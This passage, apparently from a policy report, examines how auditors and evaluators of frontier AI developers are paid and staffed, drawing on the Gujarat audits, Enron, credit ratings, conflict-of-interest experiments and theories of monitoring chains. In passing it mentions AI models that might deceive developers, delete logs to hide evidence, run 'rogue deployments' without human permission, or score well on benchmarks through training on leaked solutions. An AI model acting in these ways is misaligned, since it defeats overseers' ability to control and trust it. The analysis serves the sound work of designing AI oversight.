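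Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors get higher pay but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite the back-checks. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the sampling will still invent numbers. This argument about the package is plausible, but it is not a result of the experiment.

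The researchers estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might fade over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator reformed its audit system in 2015 and required random assignment.

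### Andersen and Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen earned millions from the consulting and ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, in one of the largest corporate failures in history, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

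A company that also buys consulting from its auditor can punish the auditor without attracting much attention. If the company dismisses its auditor after a dispute, investors may ask why, but few notice when it cancels a consulting project. For example, if an auditor makes a yearly profit of $2 million from auditing a company and $5 million from consulting for it, the company can press for a more lenient report by threatening most of that profit, without changing auditors.

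Koivula and Tlaie tell the story briefly, to support a proposal to change how AI assessors are paid. A single case can't separate the effect of consulting fees from the effects of the audit fee or bad judgement. After the scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and put auditors under a new oversight board. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it, and American companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

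Andersen's other clients deserted it. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl argues that the threat of such a collapse has since weakened, because governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business for fear that too few would remain. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000.

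### Ratings before the 2008 crash

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the safest grade. Before 2008, banks packaged loans into securities, paid an agency to rate each package and sold it to investors who relied on the grade. Scholl writes that if an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve an AAA, the bank would take it to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give undeserved grades would have lost its share of a booming market.

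Scholl's article is an opinion piece, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support its main claim. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt divided into slices of different risk. A business-oriented team rated these products, and an internal surveillance team also assessed them. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that the agency employed people who could see the risk, and that incompetence doesn't fully explain the generous ratings.

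Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in method alone can't easily explain that pattern, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody assigned companies to agencies at random.

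In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with rating agencies that required payment upfront. An agency paid in advance has less reason to fear losing that fee over an unwelcome rating. But the bank could still take its next package to another agency, which was the larger threat.

### Reputation as a defence

Defenders of the usual arrangement point out that auditors mainly sell their reputation. A clean report is useful to a company only if readers believe it, so an auditor known to be lenient should have nothing to offer. In a companion paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They also expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large firms.

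This defence works only if readers can tell a good auditor from a bad one and can refuse a report they don't trust. In Gujarat, a plant needed a report to avoid closure, and the regulator distrusted the audits so much that its review was mostly a formality. So a cheap report was as useful to a plant as an accurate one, and more useful to a dirty plant. Investors in packaged loans could have refused to buy, but many learned only in the crash which ratings had been wrong. An auditor also has a reputation among its clients, who find out that it is lenient much sooner than readers do.

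Delay weakens the deterrent further. Scholl says the rating agencies' penalties were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten their survival. In an invented example, leniency earns an agency an extra $10 million a year for seven years, after which a scandal is certain and costs it $50 million. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the extra income is worth about $49 million today and the scandal costs about $26 million, so an agency that considered only money would choose leniency.

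Andersen is the best case for reputation as a punishment, since its clients did leave, but the prospect of losing them did not make it report what it saw at Enron. Duflo and colleagues also observe that recent American history counts against the hope that a few large firms will police themselves. Reputation probably works best where errors come to light quickly. A missed software flaw may surface within days of an AI model's release, whereas the model's tendency to deceive its developer could stay hidden for years.

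AI evaluators face the same pressure even when developers don't pay them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asks what they leave unsaid to keep their access and contracts. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. A developer can seriously harm even an evaluator it doesn't pay by cutting off access to the most advanced models, because the evaluator then loses the experience that makes its opinion valuable.

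### Three ways to appoint an auditor

A company can hire its own auditor, a public body can assign a private firm, or a public body can do the audit itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares such arrangements in nine high-risk fields, mainly in the United States, to work out who should audit advanced AI. The fields include aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. The table below adapts the paper's profiles of typical auditors to the three arrangements.

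| | Company hires a private firm | Public body assigns a private firm | Public body audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak, because leniency helps the firm win the next contract | Potentially strong, because good work helps it win the next appointment | Potentially strong, under public scrutiny |
| Skill | Specialists | Specialists | Has to build expertise, which is easier when the public cares about the risk |
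| Access | Depends on the company's consent and on security clearance | Depends on the public body's powers and on security clearance | Legal powers and security clearances |
| Speed | Flexible, since firms can add staff as demand grows | Slower, because of formal tendering | Slow to expand, and can become a bottleneck |

Stein and colleagues divide each audit into designing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in all three. No public body could inspect every one of the thousands of different radio devices, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence for these, and the public body only checks the auditors. Governments tended to do more themselves where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, where risks were uncertain and claims hard to verify, where the evidence was sensitive, and where a few companies dominated the market.

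On this basis, they recommend that governments take a direct part in the most sensitive tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. They suggest that private firms under public oversight could audit security and company governance, and run tests that need only an ordinary user's access. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for this.

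The study shows which arrangements governments have adopted but does not measure how well they work. Some of its measures are crude, such as using the number of Google News results as a proxy for public concern and salaries as a proxy for how rare an auditor's skills are. It treats the potential harm from bad accounting as relatively low, although people lost their pensions at Enron. Its findings are more useful as a guide to the trade-offs than as proof that a government should copy aviation's arrangements.

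Public auditing has also failed in places. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections did not seem to be controlling pollution. In the Indonesian villages Olken studied, the problems government auditors found were mostly faulty paperwork. A government might also go easy on a developer it regards as a national champion, or be harsh on one that has criticised it.

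Public auditing may be faster than private auditing when there are few companies to audit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there are roughly five frontier developers, and argues that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. But it also warns about a proposed American framework in which government testers could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. An understaffed agency would then approve models by default, so companies would benefit from keeping its budget small.

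Having a public body assign private audit firms has the best experimental support of the three, although it was tested as part of a package that included back-checks. The arrangement was also unusual, as in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no other market for third-party audits in which the audited party did not hire its auditor directly.

The arrangement would need to change for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms with similar skills, so assigning them at random did little harm. AI has a handful of evaluators with different specialities, and a random draw might send biosecurity experts to study a model's training records. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise. A developer could then more easily guess its auditor and try to win it over, but it still couldn't dismiss the firm for an unwelcome finding.

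Assignments could also last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for complex settings where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and a frontier developer's internal systems surely qualify. But a long assignment also gives the two sides more time to start colluding, as Tirole feared, so outside checks matter more.

Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make private AI verifiers improve their methods. A verifier has little reason to invest in better tests if it gets the same work however good it is. Gujarat's accuracy bonuses are a partial answer, because auditors could still earn more by outdoing their rivals at the job the public wanted done. The bonuses relied, however, on a second reading that everyone could treat as close to the truth. A regulator could have a second group rerun an AI test on a saved copy of the same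 model, but checking an auditor's opinion of how managers respond to warnings would be much harder.

### Pooled money for AI assessors

A common fund would break the direct link between an assessor's income and the company it assesses. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay in a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as 0.05 per cent. They calculated in 2025 that this would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about as much as large American companies pay for financial audits. The fund, under an independent nonprofit, would select and pay the assessors.

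With a fixed percentage, a company can't trim its contribution after a bad report without openly breaking the formula. The proposal would also require assessors to meet entry standards, including good security and experience in finding flaws in AI systems, and to rotate after a set period if they worked with only one company. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

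Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to that fund. It supports research into ways of testing AI. Paying auditors to examine the fund's own donors would be much more delicate. If developers can stop contributing or influence who runs the fund, they can still collectively put pressure on auditors, though a single company would have to persuade others before it could punish an auditor.

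Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that governments also pay into the pool. She compares today's AI audits to the rating agencies before 2008. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled funding. Public money would make the fund less dependent on the industry but expose it to annual budget disputes. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund the outside evaluators that AI companies had promised to admit.

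Under any of these funds, a developer that dislikes the chosen assessor could pay its share and still restrict what the assessor sees. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* therefore proposes that companies make multiyear commitments of both money and access, including access to unreleased systems. It would have institutions with a record of serving the public interest run the evaluations, and it suggests pairing the national-security research group RAND with a civil-rights organisation such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

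The Gujarat results only partly support a fund. Central payment there was combined with assigned auditors and back-checks, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that a pool would achieve much if plants could still shop for a favourable auditor. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would choose the assessors, which deals with that problem, but their proposal doesn't include regular back-checks, so an assessor could do superficial work and still collect its fee.

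In a letter published in September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urged companies to rely on evaluators with full editorial control, and to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. This would make shopping harder even without a fund, because a developer gains little from one lenient evaluator if the others can publish whatever they find. The developer would still choose the groups, however, and could pick only lenient ones.

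Insurance is an alternative to pooling. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to AI laws and bills that let developers choose their verifiers, and proposes making liability insurance compulsory. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but the insurer would have to pay when its judgement proved wrong. Koivula and Tlaie describe a precedent. After a boiler explosion killed a worker at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system.

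Boiler explosions happen one at a time, and often enough for insurers to learn from them. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks may be global and affect many policyholders at once, which makes them much harder to insure. An insurer also can't lose more than it has. If it holds $5 billion and a disaster would cost $500 billion, it would bear only 1 per cent of the loss, so it has less incentive to inspect carefully.

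## Influence without a bribe through jobs, shares and funding

An evaluator who takes no money from an AI developer may still own its shares, have close friends on its staff or hope to work there. Each tie is a *conflict of interest*, because it gives the evaluator something to lose from an unfavourable finding. An evaluator with such ties may soften a report without noticing.

In an invented example, an evaluator owns $4 million of shares in the developer, her former employer. If an unfavourable report has a 10 per cent chance of cutting their value by 5 per cent, her expected loss is $20,000. She would also like to return to the developer for three years, at $1 million a year more than she earns now. If the report lowers her chance of an offer from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, she loses another $300,000 in expected pay. Selling the shares would therefore remove only about 6 per cent of her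 financial interest in a mild report.

### Five threats to independence

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes the profession's international code of ethics, sorts such influences into five types of threat. A garage that inspects used cars could face all five.

| Threat | Meaning | At the garage |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor gains or loses something depending on the finding | The mechanic owns part of the dealership |
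| Self-review | The auditor has to judge its own earlier work | The mechanic rebuilt the gearbox last month |
| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the audited party's interests | The garage advertises the dealership's cars |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too trusting | The mechanic and the salesman are old friends |
| Intimidation | Pressure deters the auditor from reporting what it found | The dealership threatens to bar the garage from its premises |

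Under the code, an accountant has to reduce each threat to an acceptable level or turn down the work, even if nobody has proved that the accountant softened a report. This is sensible, because outsiders can find out who owns shares but can't observe an auditor's state of mind. However, whether an auditor has a forbidden tie doesn't establish whether the report is accurate.

### Experiments on biased judgement

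*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The paper calls this process moral seduction. An auditor makes a series of small concessions to a client, each of which seems reasonable given the last, and still believes it is objective. Harsher penalties for lying would do little to deter such an auditor, because it doesn't believe it is lying.

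The paper is theoretical and draws on earlier experiments about how people judge evidence once they have a side. In one, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the file of a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One member of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They tried to agree on a settlement, and each predicted what a judge would award, with a cash bonus for a close guess. When participants knew their side before reading the file, the two sides' predictions were about $18,500 apart on average, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 per cent failed to settle.

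The bonus rewarded accuracy on both sides, so the wider gap suggests that participants had read the same file differently. Like the participants who knew their side in advance, auditors know who their client is before they open the first document.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes two experiments closer to auditing. In one, students read identical information about a fictional company for sale, and some acted as auditor for the buyer or the seller. Even when the researchers paid for accuracy, the seller's auditors valued the company about 30 per cent higher than the buyer's auditors did. In the other, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside party that dealt with it. Those who imagined being hired by the company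 were about 30 per cent more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules.

These clients were imaginary, and the auditors had nothing to gain from pleasing them. Bazerman and his co-authors infer that a real, long-standing client would distort judgement far more. That may be right, but a real audit also has protections that the experiments lacked, such as a second partner's review and the risk of a lawsuit. In a laboratory game, Ronald King (2002) found that people playing auditors made self-serving judgements, but that belonging to a group with strong shared norms neutralised the bias. The experiment with professionals also can't show which half judged the cases correctly, since the auditors who imagined working for the outsider may have been too harsh.

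The results probably apply best to ambiguous findings, which are common in AI evaluation. Accountants have detailed rules on when a company may record a sale, but evaluators have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model deleted a log file to hide evidence or to tidy up. The professional auditors' judgements also shifted when they merely imagined working for someone, which suggests that refusing a developer's money may not be enough to keep an evaluator impartial.

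### The people who can examine a frontier model

Examining a frontier model takes largely the same skills as building one, so evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems and previously worked in nuclear safety, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

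Many of these experts own shares in a developer. Brundage and colleagues observe that excluding everyone who does could leave too few qualified auditors. Shareholders can't always sell, because many frontier developers are private and their former employees can't easily find a buyer at short notice. An evaluator can also own a small part of a developer without choosing to, through an index fund or shares in a larger company that has invested in it.

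The prospect of a job affects more people than shares do, since an evaluator who has never worked for a developer may still want to. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit. The same pay gives METR's existing staff a reason to stay on good terms with a possible future employer. This can influence an evaluator even if no developer mentions a job, though an evaluator who later takes one may not have been thinking about it while writing the report.

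METR has also disclosed social ties to AI companies' staff. According to NPR, it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those staff. Some of the people directly involved in one METR evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. METR says it has since set up a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias. That is a reasonable way to staff a project, but METR still decides how much bias is acceptable in its own people.

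Self-review is harder to spot because it can grow out of useful work. METR designed an early approach to linking a developer's safeguards to the measured abilities of its models, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. When METR now assesses whether such a policy keeps risk low, it is partly judging its own design. Having designed the approach, METR probably understands the policies better than most reviewers, but it would also find it more awkward to conclude that the approach was misconceived.

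Large professional firms can supply people who have never worked for an AI developer, but the firms themselves have ties to developers. In mid-September 2026, a month before it admitted METR's team, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. NPR reports that Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, and that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault, its consultants would have to explain to clients why they were recommending the product.

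### Donations, free computing and goodwill

METR tries to limit the threat of self-interest by refusing developers' money. In line with this policy, Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for their review of the Hugging Face incident, although they accepted the free computing described earlier. METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations and individuals, and earns a small part of its income by giving technical advice to the European AI Office. It doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. This rule has become stricter since an earlier post, in which Barnes said METR was open to such gifts if they came from outside senior management and made up less than half of its funding.

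The policy has not left METR short of money. METR's *Updates* records that by 14 August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR could therefore lose any single developer's cooperation and still pay its staff.

It would, however, lose the access it needs to do its work. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected its spring assessment of four developers. It let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the release of its information, and was fairly selective about which redactions it challenged. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

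A careful auditor should leave out claims it can't defend. It matters more whether METR applied the same standard to claims that flattered the company, but readers can't check this because they see only the claims that remained. METR says it stands by its conclusions. One commenter on the report wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Wijk and colleagues make a similar admission about the August review of OpenAI. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they too stand by their findings. Their concern was public-spirited, since fewer invitations would mean less information for everybody. But it also fits the pattern that Moore and his co-authors describe, because a concession is easiest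 to make when it seems to serve the public, and an auditor could give the same reason for softening every report.

These admissions count in METR's favour, since few auditors disclose the pressures on their own judgement. They also show that auditors can be intimidated even when nobody threatens them.

Apollo Research, by contrast, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company has to stay out of its evaluation.

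An evaluator that charges a market price can grow without depending on wealthy donors, and a company that pays openly is not doing it a favour. But the evaluator then depends on its clients for income, as auditors usually do. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many assessors are small organisations, which makes this dependence more dangerous. METR's approach seems better suited to judging a few powerful companies, as long as donors keep giving.

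Donations can also bias an evaluator, possibly in the other direction. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and its donors may be more impressed by alarming results. A developer could fairly raise this about an unfavourable report. The spring assessment was fairly moderate, which is weak evidence against a strong lean towards alarm. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to stop.

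### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's funding concerned FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, created it with dozens of mathematicians and introduced it in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, when earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

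Some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing that OpenAI was involved. After a critic raised this on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the o3 announcement, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said the company had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

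None of this proves that OpenAI misused the problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it, but it differed from the model OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have let the earlier model use more computing on each problem. The late disclosure did more damage than the score, because readers in December believed that no developer had influenced or seen FrontierMath, and could have discounted the result if they had known otherwise.

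Epoch responded by setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that it could compare how well a model did on these and on the rest. It also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they took part. The comparison is the more useful safeguard, because it could reveal a model trained on the solutions even if OpenAI had broken its word. Epoch can keep its promise to contributors only if it refuses contracts that forbid such disclosure.

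Epoch AI's *Funders* page now names OpenAI as a partner in developing FrontierMath, and Epoch pledges there to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. The page also lists two projects with OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data, and names Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as past or current partners. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes from such work.

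The page gives the size of most donations, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, but not of the company contracts. Readers can learn that Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, but not how much of its income came from that work. Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that gains would expand its budget in the situations where its work matters most. The shares also give it a modest financial interest in the industry's success.

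### What disclosure can do

Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes questions for evaluators about potential conflicts of interest, such as financial dependence on the company being evaluated. It also bars payment that depends on the results.

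SecureBio's disclosure about OpenAI's Astra model shows what such a form can reveal. According to NPR, OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the public release, although AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with only four days. Without the disclosure, readers might have assumed the evaluation was thorough. But AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for evaluators, so it couldn't compel OpenAI to wait.

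*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, also includes potential conflicts of interest in the minimum that evaluators should report. In the September letter, AI researchers and evaluators went further, urging developers to use evaluators who reduce their conflicts as well as disclose them, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

An experiment supports asking for both. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close suggested a figure. Their suggestions averaged about $16 when they were paid for accurate guesses, about $20 when they earned more if the participant guessed too high, and about $24 when the participant also knew about this incentive. Participants discounted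 the advice, but not by enough. Some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the expected discount, or felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

The advisers were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, so a named evaluator would probably behave better. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict of interest fixes it. A reader who learns that an evaluator's closest friend works at the developer can't tell whether to discount the report by 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

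### Conflict rules and the shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose removing some ties and disclosing the rest. The lead auditor should not directly own shares in the audited company and should disclose any indirect interest. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Audit firms would also face limits on the other services they could sell to a company they audit. Under a strict version of that limit, Accenture would have to choose between auditing Anthropic and promoting its products.

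A cooling-off period after leaving the auditor is the main defence against the lure of a job with the developer. In the opening example, the evaluator stood to lose $300,000 in expected pay by writing an unfavourable report. If she couldn't join the developer for two years after leaving, the job might no longer be open, so she would have less reason to please the developer now. But a long ban makes evaluation a worse career for anyone who might want to build AI later, and auditors already struggle to match developers' pay.

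Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms not to depend heavily on any one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that earned all its fees equally from five frontier developers would get 20 per cent from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to get each below 15 per cent, and at least eleven to get each below 10. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, though an auditor could also take on smaller AI companies or other kinds of work.

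The strongest objection to strict rules is that they could leave too few people to do the audits. Suppose that 60 people could lead or carry out a deep examination of a frontier model, that 30 of them own shares in a developer, and that 15 of the others recently left jobs at one. A rule excluding both groups would leave 15 people. Auditing five developers, each with a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, would take 30. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly separate rules, each sensible on its own, can exclude most of a small pool of evaluators. The remaining 15 might also be less experienced, and evaluators who don't know where to look can miss more problems than biased ones would hide.

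Brundage and colleagues suggest allowing exceptions if the auditor justifies and prominently discloses them. Someone who has recently left a developer might work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical question while a person without such ties leads the audit. A former employee could explain how a monitoring system records its alerts, and the lead auditor would decide whether the system was adequate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lead auditor could end up leading in name only while the subcontractor does all the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings personally might help, and they cite evidence that such signatures improved financial audits.

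The shortage is also less severe for some parts of an audit. Judging whether a model's reasoning hides an intention to deceive takes rare expertise. But accountants and lawyers with no shares in AI companies could do much of the checking on whether managers followed their own release rules, provided their firms weren't also selling services to the developer. Conflict-of-interest rules could then be strict for this work at once, and become stricter for the technical work as more people learn to do it.

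## Who checks the auditor

A rule that auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit works only if someone checks what auditors own. That person can also take a bribe or hope for a job, so a third person has to check the second, and the chain has no obvious end. This is the infinite regress behind Juvenal's question about who guards the guards.

Adding a guard helps only to the extent that the guard is honest. In the earlier example of a developer hiding a failed safety test, deterring the auditor required a penalty of about $117 million when the chance of exposure was 30 per cent, but less than $6 million when it was 90 per cent. Suppose a second guard reviews every audit and would expose 90 per cent of such deals, but takes a bribe to stay silent half the time. The chance of exposure is then 45 per cent, and the penalty needed is about $61 million.

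### Where a chain of guards can end

Leonid Hurwicz discussed the regress of guards in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He observed that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", and that guards would still run out of capacity if each served several clients. Yet everyday experience suggested to him that societies enforce many rules tolerably well, so real chains of guards must end somewhere.

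For Hurwicz, enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them, even when illegal options are counted. A chain of guards can therefore work if at least one guard has the power to discipline those below and its own reasons to stay honest. Hurwicz thought that a few people, whom he called "intervenors", have ethics that rule out corruption and enough power or standing to discourage it in others. He gave certain judges as an example.

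Self-interest can also give supervisors a reason to keep their subordinates honest. Voters can dismiss elected supervisors who fail to protect them, and ambition can motivate unelected officials. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested. The arrests advanced the judicial officials' careers and protected them from blame. But officials who hope to work next for the industry they oversee may have the opposite incentive.

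Voters can act only on what they learn, so relying on them to check the auditor depends on publicity. In the Indonesian villages Olken studied, auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, and audits had the strongest effect where the village head faced an election soon. A missing load of gravel is easy to understand and affects everyone who uses the road, but very few people will change their vote because an agency missed weaknesses in an auditor's working papers.

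Hurwicz also suggested a circle of three guards. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. This works, he said, if watching someone is enough to make them truthful. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objected that the circle seems vulnerable to collusion, partly because each guard has indirect control over its own monitor. Each of three AI evaluators reviewing one another's reports would have a similar reason to be lenient, since its own report would be reviewed next.

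### The rising price of honesty

Strulovici then asked whether a chain of guards could work if each new guard checked the one before. In his model, a guard can investigate the previous guard, do nothing, or make an accusation without investigating. A guard that finds wrongdoing can also sell its silence. If a guard makes an accusation, the next guard is asked to check whether the accusation was unfounded.

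Two conditions have to hold for such guards to be truthful. A guard's reward for exposing wrongdoing has to be at least as large as the fine the wrongdoer would pay, or the two would both gain from a bribe. The expected fine for an unfounded accusation also has to be at least as large as the reward, or the guard would accuse without looking. If *q* is the chance that the next guard accuses a guard who has done this, then leaving out the risk of false accusations against honest guards,

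next guard's reward ≥ this guard's fine ≥ this guard's reward / q

Because *q* is below 1, each guard's reward has to be larger than the previous guard's. If the first guard's reward is $1 million and *q* is 80 per cent, for example, the fine for an unfounded accusation and the second guard's reward each have to be at least $1.25 million. The eleventh guard's reward has to be at least $9.3 million, and the thirty-first guard's at least about $808 million.

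Any real budget eventually runs out, and the guard at that point can't be given enough reason to be truthful. The guard before it then has no honest check to fear, so it has no reason to investigate, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier guard, back to the first. Strulovici proved that if rewards are limited, no guard in such a chain investigates truthfully.

The theorem assumes that guards have no ethics, that any two neighbours can strike a deal, and that investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing. It also assumes that the chain can end as soon as a guard reports finding nothing. In an extension where somebody checks those guards too, the proof works only if the chances of catching an unfounded accusation and of catching a guard who shirked or hid evidence add up to less than 100 per cent. The result might therefore not hold if detection is better than that. The theorem gives strong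 reason to doubt that layers of supervision can work through fines and rewards alone, but it does not show that supervision is useless.

### Evidence that somebody can check again

A guard is also easier to keep honest if later guards can examine the same evidence. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, used the example of an athlete who gives two blood samples. Once the first is used up, the laboratory testing the second can report whatever suits it, because no sample will be left to contradict it. Since the second report won't depend on the truth, the first laboratory gains nothing by testing honestly. The argument holds for 1,000 samples too, because everyone can foresee that the supply might run down to the last one.

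Unlike evidence that gets used up when examined, a mathematical proof can be checked any number of times. Strulovici showed that when evidence can be rechecked like this, suitable payments can make even unethical investigators truthful. The payments reward reports that later findings confirm and penalize those they contradict, with larger sums for more surprising reports.

Preserving evidence is useful in AI audits because auditors can rerun a test on a saved copy of a model without degrading it, provided the developer keeps the copy and lets them use it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face incident, so nobody could reproduce its behaviour for the investigators. An engineer's memory of a meeting can't be retested in the same way, because it fades and the first interview may change it.

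When evidence can't be checked again, at least one person in the chain has to care about the truth. Suppose one guard in five refuses bribes on principle and reports anyone who offers one. A developer that has to bribe three guards in a row would succeed only about 51 per cent of the time and would be reported the rest of the time. This protection disappears if the developer can choose the guards, because it will look for three known to take bribes.

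### Rahman's secret tests

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, by the economist David Rahman (2012), proposes a contract for checking a guard without hiring another one. The contract makes the guard responsible for monitoring, even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else can see what the guard saw. Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same title explains the contract using a restaurant as an example.

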